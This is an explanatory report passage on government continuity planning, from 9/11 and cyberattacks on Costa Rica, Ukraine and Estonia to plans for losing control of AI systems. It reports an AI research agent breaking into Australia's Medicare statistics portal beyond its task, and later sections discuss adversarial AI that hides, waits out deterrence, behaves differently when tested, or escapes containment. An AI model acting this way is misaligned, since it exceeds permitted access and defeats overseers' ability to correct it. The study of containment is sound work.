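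Meanwhile, the Secret Service had asked for fighters from the Air National Guard at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. An agent with a telephone at each ear relayed instructions from the White House to the Guard's commander. The first fighter was in the air at 10:38, and the pilots who took off from 10:42 onward had permission to decide for themselves whether to shoot. Two groups of fighters were circling the capital under opposite rules. The Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew about the second group, and Bush first heard of it from the Commission in 2004.

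The Commission doubted NORAD officials' claim that they would have stopped United 93. It estimated that the plane would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, at least eight minutes before the shootdown order reached the air defense center.

Some lower-level staff did much better by not waiting for permission. FAA controllers in Boston skipped the official procedure and called the air defenders directly about American 11. That gave the military nine minutes' notice, the most it had for any of the four hijacked planes. The FAA's command center in Virginia stopped all takeoffs nationwide while executives at headquarters were still discussing it. Soon afterward the center's operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the country to land, and about 4,500 did so safely.

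The same command center followed the chain of command in handling United 93. At 9:36, controllers in Cleveland offered to ask a nearby base for fighters, and the command center told them that people far above them had to decide. At 9:49, it pressed headquarters for a decision, and an official replied that "everybody just left the room." Nobody at headquarters asked the military for help with the flight.

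### The line of succession

By late morning the people at the top of the line of succession were well spread out. Bush was in the air, Cheney was under the White House, Hastert was on his way to a secure site, and Secretary of State Colin Powell was in Peru.

Luck had a lot to do with this. Soon after the second impact, an FAA official told a senior Secret Service agent that more planes were missing, but the warning never reached Cheney's guards, and he stayed in his office until just before 9:36. M. Miller Baker, writing for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, points out that United 93 took off about 40 minutes late. If it had left on time and the hijacking had otherwise gone the same way, it could have reached Washington soon after 9:30, with Cheney at his desk and the House in session. Baker adds that the shelter might not have survived a direct hit on the White House.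 If Bush had also been in Washington, attacks on the White House and the Capitol could have killed the president and the first three people in the line of succession while the fourth was abroad.

Keeping Bush safe made it harder for him to govern. He wanted to fly straight back to Washington, but Cheney, the Secret Service and his staff talked him out of it. He told the Commission that he had a duty to protect the continuity of the presidency. At Barksdale, the room intended for his statement had no telephones or electrical outlets. Offutt had beds for fifty people and a command center built for much worse emergencies, and there he could consult his advisers properly, about six hours after the second impact. Late in the afternoon he overruled his aides and flew back.

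### Evacuating Congress

The Capitol had written emergency procedures that used alarms, voice-mail and messages to members' beepers. *Hill Re-Examines Evacuation Policy* (Sparks 2001) reports that the most effective warnings still came by word of mouth, including from a police officer who ran from door to door. Time's *The Day of the Attack* reports that the building was not on heightened alert for half an hour after the attack in New York. Hastert could not reach the Senate's leaders, so he decided alone to close the House, which recessed at 9:53. According to the U.S. Senate, the official order to evacuate came at 10:15, by which time United 93 could already have been overhead.

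Many people had left by then. A witness quoted by PBS remembered police officers shouting at everyone to "run like hell," not the orderly evacuation that staff had practiced. Helicopters took the congressional leaders out of the city. ABC News' *Key Leaders Whisked to Secure Sites* reports that eight leaders were flown to Mount Weather. CNN's *9/11* (2002) puts the number of leaders at eleven.

The police assumed that the other members would go home. Instead, they wandered around outside with telephones that did not work, and several hundred ended up at police headquarters, following the news on a four-inch black-and-white television. Staff had practiced getting out of the building, but nobody had decided where the members should go next or how to reach them. Having so many members in one place also exposed them to another attack, which could have raised the problems of replacing members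 and reaching a quorum.

Cold War planners never found out whether leaders would leave their families behind. On September 11, Richard Gephardt, the House minority leader, kissed his wife goodbye and left, although he worried about how to protect his family. His decision may not show what leaders would do in a nuclear war, because nobody expected a hydrogen bomb to fall on Washington that afternoon.

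### Two verdicts on the plans

Cheney told the Commission that the process for continuity of government had worked "pretty well." Richard Clarke, who ran the White House video conference that morning, called the plans "inadequate" in ABC News' *'Shadow Government' Readies for Next 9/11* (2003). Cheney was thinking mainly of the presidency, and the plans did get him, Bush and Hastert to safety. Clarke was thinking of the departments, which the White House had told to staff alternative headquarters outside Washington as soon as possible. Their staff got stuck in traffic as people left the city, and many arrived very late, whereas the roads had been clear in the 1955 drill.

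At least one department had hardly prepared. A security officer locked out of his building told Time that there was supposed to be a plan to take his cabinet secretary 50 miles out of the city, "but none of that has been done."

The September 11 attacks were a much easier test than the one the planners had prepared for. The last plane crashed 77 minutes after the first impact. The president and everyone in the line of succession survived, so nobody had to take over an office, and no regional staff had to run a department. Mobile telephones failed in Washington and the Capitol's switchboard worked only on and off, but the city kept its electricity and most of its networks. Officials who could not reach one another could still watch the same television broadcasts. The day is good evidence that leaders can lose touch with one another even when most of the equipment works, but it does not show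 how they would have governed without power or networks, or after a week of attacks.

### The officials who stayed away

Part of the emergency arrangement stayed in place for many months after the attack. In late October or early November 2001, the government began rotating 75 or more officials through two fortified sites on the East Coast, according to CBS News' *The Shadow Government*. The officials lived underground, usually for 90 days, and could not bring their families or tell anyone where they were. If an attack crippled Washington, they would try to limit disruption to food, water, energy, communications and public order, and later rebuild the government. Departments including Justice and Treasury had completed plans to give such officials legal powers they did not normally hold.

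The teams of the 1980s were built around possible presidents, but most of these officials were senior civil servants. "You have to have people there who really know the functions of government," an official explained in Government Executive's *Shadow government remains on alert in remote locations* (2002). By September 2003 only a small number were still in hiding. Clarke said that the government had also trained people in Los Angeles and Chicago to take over if Washington disappeared without warning. This approach, called devolution, does not depend on officials getting out of Washington.

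Newspapers and magazines had mentioned the continuity plan in October 2001 (Federation of American Scientists, 2002), but it attracted little attention until The Washington Post described the rotation on March 1, 2002. Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, said that day that Congress had "not been informed at all" about the continuity government's role, its location or when its powers would take effect (CNN, 2002). Trent Lott, the Republican leader, had not known either but did not mind, because he thought telling even ten senators would amount to telling the world.

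The White House replied that it had told the right people, and Hastert's spokesman confirmed that the speaker had received a full briefing. Daschle was not in the line of succession, but Senator Robert Byrd, the president pro tempore, came directly after Hastert. Byrd's office said he had not been briefed, according to CBS News' *White House Casts Light On 'Shadow'*. The White House then released records showing that it had briefed two Senate officials on September 22, and administration officials said that Byrd had declined a similar briefing two days later. Democracy Now! reports that the two Senate officials denied that their briefing had covered the executive branch's plans. If they were right, the deaths of the president, vice president and speaker might have left Byrd leading an emergency government he had never heard of.

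Fleischer defended the secrecy by pointing to the Greenbrier, where publicity had turned an expensive bunker into a tourist attraction. As with the teams of the 1980s, that was a better reason to hide the locations than to hide the arrangement itself. Government Executive reported in August 2002, five months after the Post's story exposed the rotation, that 75 to 100 officials were still taking turns in the bunkers.

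## Governments that kept working through cyberattacks

On September 11, officials lost touch with one another even though most of their equipment worked. After a cyberattack, officials may be able to meet in person but unable to collect taxes or look up a patient's allergies. Costa Rica's government was in roughly that position for several months of 2022. That same year, Ukraine began moving state records abroad to protect them from the Russian invasion. Estonia had already arranged for a data center in Luxembourg for a similar purpose. These countries' difficulty was with records and the computer systems needed to use them, and nobody had to ask who was lawfully in charge.

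### Costa Rica without its computers

In April 2022 Conti, a criminal group reportedly based in Russia, attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Conti had also copied tax returns and company records, and demanded $20 million not to publish them. The tax-filing and customs systems went down, and within days the group had reached the science and technology ministry and the national weather service. On May 31 a second group, Hive, attacked the Social Security Fund, which runs public hospitals and clinics, and demanded $5 million. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case file from a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center, lists 27 public institutions among the targets.

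Costa Rica's government refused to pay the ransom and improvised. The treasury did its work by hand, according to MSSP Alert's *Costa Rica Ransomware Attack*, and the finance ministry postponed the deadline for filing taxes. Customs officers used a temporary system until the regular one reopened after two months, on June 24 (EY's *Costa Rica reopens Customs Information System* (2022)). In May, after talks with the unions, the government agreed to pay advances to about 3,160 teachers who could not receive their paychecks.

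These substitutes kept the state going, but the customs shutdown still caused losses. The country's foreign trade chamber put them at $125 million in the first 48 hours, though that was an early estimate from the businesses affected.

Hospitals had a harder time. The Social Security Fund had to shut down all its critical systems, including the digital file that holds each patient's complete history. The Council of Europe's *Costa Rica, breve reseña sobre el incidente, tratamiento y respuesta*, a presentation on the attacks, reports that the fund's platforms were down for about two months and that treatment, surgery, appointments and laboratory results were delayed. CCDCOE says the effects ended in late June, which fits the finance ministry but is probably too early for the hospitals, since Hive did not attack until May 31.

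Paper forms let staff record new information when computers are down, but staff can consult existing records only if somebody printed or copied them beforehand. A customs officer can take down a new declaration on a blank form, for example, but a doctor who needs last year's test results depends on a copy made before the attack.

Working on paper also creates a backlog. The tax platform counted as restored from June 26 and the ministry's public lookup service from July 12, but EY notes that the tax authority could extend its own deadlines if the backlog was more than its staff could handle. Customs issued mandatory rules for moving from the temporary system back to the regular one. This is a mundane form of reconstitution, and it requires staff who are already busy.

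### Backups with nowhere to run

On April 20, the finance ministry's head of information technology, Alicia Avendaño, gave an interview to the news site AmeliaRueda.com. *Tras más de 72 horas, Hacienda desconoce impacto y alcance del hackeo* (2022) reports that the ministry had backup copies of its information but no alternate system that could immediately continue its services. In FEMA's terms, it had protected its essential records but had no hot or warm site for them. Keeping a second set of working machines and trained staff costs much more than copying data every night, and the GAO audits of the 1970s suggest that departments easily put off that kind of expense.

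Avendaño also said that the ministry would not know how much damage the attackers had done until it finished a forensic analysis with experts from Microsoft. The analysis was worth waiting for because staff cannot choose a clean backup until they know when the intrusion began. NBC News reported that the emergency declaration dates the first break-in to April 12, but the ministry's systems failed on about April 17 or 18. A backup made between those dates might contain the attackers' software, and restoring it could let them back in.

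The recovery was incomplete. QCostarica's *Costa Rica did not pay hackers, rather millions to restore data* puts the cost at $25 million, the same as the two ransoms combined. It quotes the head of the technology ministry as saying that some patients' clinical data had disappeared forever. Paying might not have saved the data either, since the government would have had to trust the attackers to unlock the files.

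### An emergency without an enemy clause

Rodrigo Chaves became president of Costa Rica on May 8, three weeks into the attack, and declared a national emergency the same day. He said the country was in a "state of war." The handover of the presidency went ahead on schedule because ransomware could not affect the two things it required, a lawful winner and an oath.

The declaration's legal basis was much less dramatic than the president's language. La Gaceta's *Nº 43542-MP-MICITT* (2022), the text of the decree in the official gazette, cites a general emergencies law that covers risks of natural and human origin. Because this all-hazards provision was already in place, Costa Rica's lawyers did not have to decide, as Arizona's would, whether a gang of extortionists was an enemy.

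The declaration let the president hire outside security experts without waiting for the legislature, according to teiss' *Costa Rica declares national emergency amid Conti cyberattacks*. The government also set up a permanent situation room of senior officials and took technical help from Microsoft, Spain, Israel and the United States. These steps helped, but the customs system still didn't come back until nearly seven weeks after the declaration. Emergency powers remove delays in hiring and spending but do little to speed up checking and rebuilding servers, which probably accounted for most of the wait.

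### Ukraine's registers go abroad

Russia could bomb or capture Ukraine's data centers as well as hack them. This put the country's land, company and population registers at risk, and without them a refugee might later be unable to prove they owned a house.

Ukraine's legal preparations were incomplete. A week before the invasion of February 24, 2022, parliament passed a law on cloud services, which let customers use computers that a provider runs elsewhere. The digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, later credited the law with allowing the transfer of registers, according to dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services* (2025). But the law firm Baker McKenzie noted that, between readings, legislators had added a sentence prohibiting the use of data centers outside Ukraine to process legally protected personal data. The firm did not think the authorities had intended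 such a broad ban.

Later events support the lawyers' worry that the new law was not enough by itself. On March 12 the cabinet adopted a resolution allowing national and local authorities to put their systems on cloud servers abroad. Within another week parliament had passed its own law. The Verkhovna Rada's *Ukraine strengthens its cybersecurity under the martial law* (2022) describes this law as letting state bodies use foreign cloud servers for their systems and public registers. Fixing the legal problem took less than a month in wartime, and it depended on a cabinet and a parliament that could still meet.

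Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad* reports that officials could store the copies on separate physical media in Ukrainian embassies or on cloud servers in other countries until six months after the end of martial law. They could not store them in occupied territory, Russia, countries under sanctions, or members of military and customs alliances with those states, such as Belarus and Armenia.

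The two kinds of storage protect against different dangers. A disk in an embassy safe can't be reached over a network, but its data is only as recent as the last delivery. A cloud server can stay current to the minute and can run a service as well as preserve its data. However, an attacker with the right password could reach it from anywhere.

By June 2022 about 150 registries, or backups of them, had been moved abroad or were under discussion, according to George Dubinskiy, a deputy minister cited in GigaLaw's *Ukrainian Government Officials Start Storing Data Outside Country*. The figure includes transfers still being negotiated, so the number actually abroad was lower. It also combines registries with backups. A backup preserves the record if a missile hits the original, but the original remains in Ukraine, where an occupying army could read it and learn who owned what and where they lived.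 The government can prevent that only by moving the registry abroad and erasing the local copy.

The arrangement was temporary at first, but in February 2025 the government decided that registers could remain in foreign data centers after the war. This seems harmless because it changes where the records are kept and gives no official more power over citizens, though making an emergency measure permanent is usually a bad sign in continuity planning.

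### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia made its arrangements in peacetime. Many of its official records exist only digitally, and DW's *World's first 'data embassy'* cites the lack of a paper trail as one reason for wanting a copy abroad. If Estonia lost its land register, there might be no paper deeds to rebuild it from.

A data embassy is a data center that one state controls on another's territory. Estonia's is in Betzdorf, Luxembourg, inside a facility that Luxembourg's government owns. According to e-Estonia's *Data embassy*, the Estonian state's own account, it has the highest security rating for such facilities, remains entirely under Estonian control, and can run the most critical services as well as store backups. The backups cover areas including taxes, land, businesses, pensions, legislation and identity documents. If an attack disabled the servers in Tallinn, officials could in principle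 start the services in Luxembourg and use them from wherever they were, an option that Costa Rica's finance ministry did not have.

The Vienna Convention of 1961 bars a host country's police from entering an embassy without permission, but nobody had tested whether it would protect servers. Laura Kask, a lawyer involved in the project, explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out. Estonia and Luxembourg (2017) therefore signed their own agreement. It invokes the spirit of the Vienna Convention, but calls the Convention "not sufficient" for hosting data and gives the premises their own immunities. Monaco opened a similar e-embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

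Immunity bars Luxembourg's courts and police from seizing the servers, but it doesn't protect them from hackers. Estonia also depends on Luxembourg for electricity, network connections and continued good relations. These are "external dependencies" in FEMA's sense, and a treaty makes them more reliable but doesn't give Estonia control over them.

Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg is public, as is the town where the data is stored. The treaty would be much less useful if it were secret, because Estonia needs Luxembourg's courts to know that the immunity exists. The Greenbrier bunker, by contrast, lost its value once a newspaper had described it.

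### Copies of a false record

All of these arrangements work best against loss. They are much less help if someone quietly changes the original.

Suppose attackers get into a land register in January and change the owner of twenty properties a week. Nobody notices until July, when 520 entries are false. A backup abroad that updates within minutes contains the same 520 false entries. If the registry instead keeps nightly copies for thirty days, the oldest dates from early June and already contains more than 400 of them. Only a copy from before January has no false entries, and the registry won't have one if it deletes old copies to save space.

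Restoring the December copy also erases half a year of genuine sales. Staff would have to re-enter those sales from evidence the attackers could not reach, such as signed deeds in notaries' offices or bank records of payments. A country without paper records may have little such evidence.

Estonia uses a system called KSI blockchain to detect changes to its records. Software computes a short code from each record, and the code changes completely if anyone alters even one character. The codes go into a chain in which each entry depends on those before it, so an attacker cannot replace an old code without disturbing the later entries. Anyone who doubts a record can compute its code again and compare it with the original. If they differ, the record has changed, and the dates of the codes help staff find the last good copy.

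This check catches someone who tampers with the stored file directly. It is much weaker against an attacker who steals a registrar's password and enters a false sale in the ordinary way, because the system gives the false entry a valid code. To catch that, someone has to check the register against outside evidence, for example by writing to owners whenever a property changes hands. An AI system that could imitate routine entries over months would make such outside checks more valuable, since nothing in the entries would look odd.

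### Proving who is asking

Somebody must have the authority to order a restoration, and the technicians must be able to verify that an order came from that person. This is difficult after an intruder has been using employees' accounts. An email that appears to come from the chief of information security may come from the intruder, and so may the message confirming it.

Cyberattacks can disable the systems that verify people's identities. Estonia's backups include data on identity documents, and Ukraine's backup rules cover the state demographic register. Both choices make sense because, if the identity service fails, it locks out civil servants who can log in only with a digital identity, as well as the technicians needed to repair it.

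A few simple precautions would break this circle. An agency can keep a printed list of the people who may order a restoration, with their photographs and telephone numbers, and can lock emergency login devices in a safe that two people must open together. After an attack, staff would collect new passwords in person. An attacker on the network can't alter a printed list, but the list soon goes out of date unless someone has the job of replacing it.

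### Ninety-two days in Australia

Costa Rica knew that it was under attack, but for most of the winter of 2026 the Australian government did not know that an AI agent had broken into one of its systems.

OpenAI had given the agent a research task on medical spending, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on June 19, after failing to get unpublished data from a health statistics agency, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It took public and non-public data, read some internal program files and left a small test file. OpenAI's own review found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records or kept any access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare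 breach* (2026)).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delays through emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody opened it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

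The prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, 29 more before it wrote to the Australian government, and nine inside the government. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologizes for the breach and for the company's handling of it. Australia now plans a regulator that could penalize AI companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly." That would mostly shorten the 29 days, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't found, and a reporting duty wouldn't make officials read the inbox sooner.

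*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department and other agencies, is fairly frank about the government's part in what went wrong. It found the incident processes well designed for malicious cyber activity but not for a novel event like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. Somani, Friedman and colleagues had found no clear threshold for declaring an AI emergency, and here the response to a real incident stalled for lack of a similar threshold at a much lower level of danger.

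This agent only read data, but if it had altered the statistics, officials might have used false figures all winter, and they would have learned of it only because an American company went back through its logs. In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office's *Management of cyber security incidents* had also found that neither Services Australia nor the financial intelligence agency was well placed to ensure business continuity or disaster recovery after a significant cyber incident.

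### A week of outages

Officials can also mistake other failures for an attack. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, a striking number of large systems failed in the United States. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected the explanations in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

| Date | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nov. 11 | Microsoft 365 email and office tools, worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had been deploying since the summer |
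| Nov. 13 | The FAA's network, which stopped departures nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction |
| Nov. 16 | Some JPMorgan Chase transactions | A software bug |
| Nov. 16 | United Airlines' system | None reported |
| Nov. 17 | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| Nov. 17 | Marriott's website and app sign-ins | A technical issue |
| Nov. 17 | A National Security Agency network for classified communications | Routine maintenance, according to the agency |

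The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and the companies said much the same. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its failure. The connection with AI is indirect. In October, researchers using AI had found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and organizations had rushed to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did not come back up properly after being patched, and that this had happened at the NSA.

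On the evening of November 17, a continuity planner could have listed an aviation shutdown, trouble at the country's largest bank, a worldwide email failure and a silent intelligence network, all within seven days. A plan that activated automatically on such a list would have sent officials to their relocation sites because of some bad software updates. The false missile warning of November 1979 posed the same problem, but it lasted only minutes and staff could check it against a second radar. For a failed server, the closest equivalent to a second radar is a good log of recent changes, stored where the failure cannot affect it, so that staff can reverse the last update and see whether the system recovers.

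A cluster of accidental failures can also hide an attack. On November 24 a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that attackers had breached an unclassified CIA system that handles information from public sources. Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that it was not clear who was responsible or what they had taken.

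## Government plans for losing control of an AI system

When an AI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, officials had procedures for malicious hackers but none that fitted the agent. A few researchers are now writing plans for much worse incidents, in which no one controls the AI systems and regaining control would be extremely costly. Gruetzemacher's framework is the first to match kinds of incident to kinds of shutdown.

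He divides the work much as computer security teams do, into detecting an incident, verifying that it is real, responding and recovering. He sets aside detection and verification to concentrate on the response, which begins with containment. "Threat neutralization" then removes the danger so that officials can safely lift the containment.

Containment works by taking away what an AI system needs to run. Gruetzemacher lists data centers, networks, robots, factories and electric power, roughly in order of how much shutting each one down would harm people.

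### Circuit breakers for accidents

In an accident, such as a feedback loop among trading programs, nothing is trying to defeat the response, so disconnecting the systems from one another may be enough. Gruetzemacher proposes doing this with circuit breakers that trip automatically when a reading passes a limit and that people can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety reading goes out of range.

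He proposes breakers at several levels. A company could install automatic kill switches, limit how fast a system makes decisions, and require human approval at certain points. A national regulator could order shutdowns across whole industries or split the country's networks into sections. Governments could also agree in advance on how to shut systems down in several countries at once. Someone has to order these national and international measures, so they are not really automatic and might come too late to stop a failure that spreads within minutes.

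Gruetzemacher wants a breaker to disconnect the system by default if the breaker fails. This is sensible for a trading program but riskier for an AI system that dispatches ambulances, because a faulty breaker could stop the service for no reason, and dispatchers would need another way to work.

He argues that governments and companies could install circuit breakers now with fairly little political opposition, since other industries already accept them. Deciding what should trip them may be harder. An exchange can watch a price index, but it is much less obvious what to measure when AI systems in several industries start reacting to one another.

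### Escalation against an adversarial system

An AI system that works against its overseers would adapt to the response, and a breaker that resets quickly might let it resume. For these cases, Gruetzemacher proposes escalation. Officials would first isolate particular systems, then disrupt networks, and finally shut down infrastructure. Each successive step would need approval from more senior people, and each measure would stay in place until someone verified that the threat was gone.

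He takes the idea from nuclear strategists of the 1960s, who described ladders of increasingly severe moves in a crisis. Those moves were partly signals to the other side, while the AI version is mainly meant to keep the response proportionate and to settle who may approve which moves.

| Class | Scale of the restrictions | Accident | Adversarial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
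| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, dividing national networks | Cutting networks, denying computing power, joint action with other countries |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

As a rule of thumb, officials should use a class of measures when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause. Gruetzemacher admits that the boundaries are vague. He also expects a jump between Class 0 and Class 1, because a system that had spread beyond one data center would probably not have stopped at two or three.

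Escalating one step at a time is poorly suited to one of his own scenarios, in which a capable system has just broken free and has no backups yet. If officials began with closer monitoring and waited for approval to go further, they could miss the short period when the system was easiest to stop, so they would need permission to skip steps.

Class 1 measures work only if the AI system depends on equipment that the authorities can reach. Class 2 measures would probably harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for cases where humanity is about to lose its power to decide anything. He wants near certainty and approval from the highest political level before anyone uses them, though he concedes that reaching near certainty may take time.

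He also suggests that if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure, a protocol might have to start the shutdown without further orders. This is the weakest part of the plan. He generally considers automatic triggers unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive. Losing contact with officials is also poor evidence of an AI catastrophe. On September 11, officers could not find the secretary of defense because he was helping the wounded in a parking lot. It would be safer to devolve the decision to a deputy in another city with lawful authority and some independent source of information, who could at least check for other signs of a catastrophe before cutting the power.

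### Lifting the containment

A contained AI system might persist in some form and resume operating once officials restored networks or power. Gruetzemacher therefore insists on removing the threat before lifting the containment measures. After an accident, this could be as simple as disabling whatever had let the systems coordinate. Operators would then restart their machines in a limited "safe mode" to check them.

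Confirming that the system was gone would be much harder after an adversarial incident. Michael Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, has suggested using specialized AI to hunt it down. Gruetzemacher points out that this AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, so a government already struggling with one such system would be releasing another. The surest method is to leave some of the measures in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would do so unless the damage was already close to existential.

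Officials might therefore have to govern for months without networks they had switched off themselves. After ordinary criminals attacked Costa Rica's customs system, the government needed about two months to reopen it, even with working electricity and foreign help throughout.

Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery by its speed and by whether government continued and people could still change course afterward. He would consider a recovery inadequate if it restored infrastructure but concentrated power. This standard is close to what continuity planners mean by reconstitution. An AI incident makes reconstitution harder because its end is less obvious than the end of a missile attack. An official who wanted to keep emergency powers could always say that the AI system might still be running undetected. A plan should therefore name in advance who declares the incident over, and should choose people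 who would not lose power by doing so.

### Two kinds of resilience

Gruetzemacher uses "resilience" in two senses, and considers it easier to achieve than either slowing AI development or working out how to give AI systems the right goals.

The first kind keeps containment possible by relying on physical and mathematical limits that no AI could get around, however capable it became. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from equipment under human control, with the check built into the hardware so that software could not override it. Power plants would have the physical shutdown controls described earlier, and restarting a plant would take two people on site. Engineers would still have to turn these sketches into working designs. Gruetzemacher does not know which organization could manage such a large project, and many of the measures would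 do little unless most countries adopted them.

The second kind makes a shutdown survivable. It includes stocks of medicine, spare sources of power, and food supplies that do not depend on a few fragile networks. Cold regions would need a plan for heating if the gas supply failed in winter. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings. The second kind also includes continuity of government, although he is skeptical of existing plans for it.

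This second kind would also be useful after a severe solar storm or a conventional cyberattack, which is a good reason to start with it.

### Would leaders act sooner?

Gruetzemacher claims that better-prepared leaders will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown, but he cites no historical cases. The reasoning is sound within limits, as a hypothetical numerical example shows.

Suppose an uncontrolled AI system would kill ten million people and a national shutdown would certainly stop it. If the shutdown would kill five million, a leader trying to save the most lives should order it only when the threat is at least 50 percent likely to be real. If food stocks and backup power cut deaths from the shutdown to 500,000, that threshold falls to 5 percent. The lower threshold matters because early evidence will probably be thin.

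By the same numbers, a leader who acted every time the probability reached 5 percent would be wrong nineteen times out of twenty. Each mistake would kill half a million people, and no government would survive the first. The week of outages in November 2026 shows how easily a run of unrelated failures could look like grounds for a shutdown. Better preparation reduces the harm from a false alarm but makes leaders more willing to act on weaker evidence, so verification becomes more important.

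September 11 gives the claim modest support. The FAA's operations manager grounded the country's aircraft without waiting for executives, while the decision to shoot down an airliner went to the president. Grounding the aircraft was expensive but safe and reversible. But the rules required high-level approval for a shootdown, so the difference may have had little to do with safety or reversibility.

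Leaders would also have to trust the preparations. A president who knew how badly official reviews had misjudged the continuity plans of the 1970s might reasonably doubt assurances that the food would last.

Gruetzemacher limits this benefit to adversarial incidents, since a circuit breaker trips without anyone's permission. That seems slightly too narrow, because whoever sets the breaker's limit will probably set it lower if each unnecessary trip does little harm.

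### Would it deter an AI system?

Gruetzemacher also hopes that resilience would deter an AI system from trying to take control. Resilience would make such an attempt harder to plan and the threat of a shutdown more credible. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed.

The deterrence argument is much more speculative. It applies only to an AI system that makes long-term plans, knows about the preparations and believes in them. The system must also prefer its present situation to a gamble, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that one expecting to be replaced soon might take large risks. The system might instead wait and hide more carefully, which would look like successful deterrence to its overseers, at least for a while. Gruetzemacher cites no evidence that AI systems respond to such preparations, so the case for stocking food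 should not depend on deterrence.

### No agreed starting point

All of this assumes that someone has decided an emergency exists. In a study for RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for an emergency response, partly because of problems with detection. Governments and companies do not agree on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Most of the available evidence comes from developers, who test their models before release and monitor them afterward, and few independent evaluators check the results. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use, and people can modify openly available models with little oversight.

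AI companies' published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation either. If two companies saw the same behavior in their models, one might alert the government while the other handled it internally. Delay could be decisive, because containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control with criteria for detecting it, better tracking of computing resources, and protection for employees who report dangers. They also want developers to write escalation protocols, practice them regularly, and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. Asking this of developers is reasonable while an AI system remains in its developer's data center. But a company cannot cut a national network or ration electricity, so a government would need its own measures for anything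 in Gruetzemacher's Class 1 or above.

### Counting the capabilities

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested a way to identify the abilities a government would need in an AI crisis. They think governments spend too much effort predicting which crisis will come. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as they did with Covid-19. They propose imagining a wide range of crises and looking for abilities that are useful in many of them.

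They collected about 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar scenarios, they picked three yes-or-no features for each group and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. For loss of control, the features were whether access to the AI was concentrated in a few hands, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had been improving itself.

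They then listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing AI models that are already in use. For each scenario, the raters asked:

1. Does the scenario call for this capability?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time?
3. Would the response fail without it?

They also scored how effective the capability would be and how much harm it would do to others.

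The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Its own members did the rating, giving each capability at most two ratings per scenario. In the most demanding loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable at the same time. The biological scenarios needed far fewer. The raters thought a government could usually improvise only one of the 13. They put the gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise at 62 percent for loss of control and 36 percent for cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing."

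A short calculation made for this report shows why this would be so serious. Suppose a response needs twelve capabilities, each with an independent 90 percent chance of working. The chance that all twelve work is 0.9^12, or about 28 percent. For the whole response to have a 90 percent chance of working, each capability would have to work more than 99 percent of the time.

Backups help a great deal. If every capability had an independent substitute that was also 90 percent reliable, each pair would fail once in a hundred times, and the chance of complete success would rise to about 89 percent. The Reagan planners prepared three teams for the same reason. But failures are rarely independent in practice. A single network failure could disable both a capability and its substitute, which would remove most of the benefit.

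The figure of 12 deserves less confidence than the arithmetic. It is the highest count for any scenario, and it comes from a few people's judgments about things no government has tried. Their test was also generous, because it counted a capability as indispensable if another necessary measure depended on it. The true number could still be higher, since the team left 52 capabilities unrated. Mengesha and colleagues call the results illustrative and say a different team would have chosen different scenarios.

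Their ranking of measures may be more useful. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under most of the priorities a government might adopt. But the team found that containing AI models already in use could change the course of a crisis in 32 percent of scenarios, and mobilizing institutions in only 4 percent.

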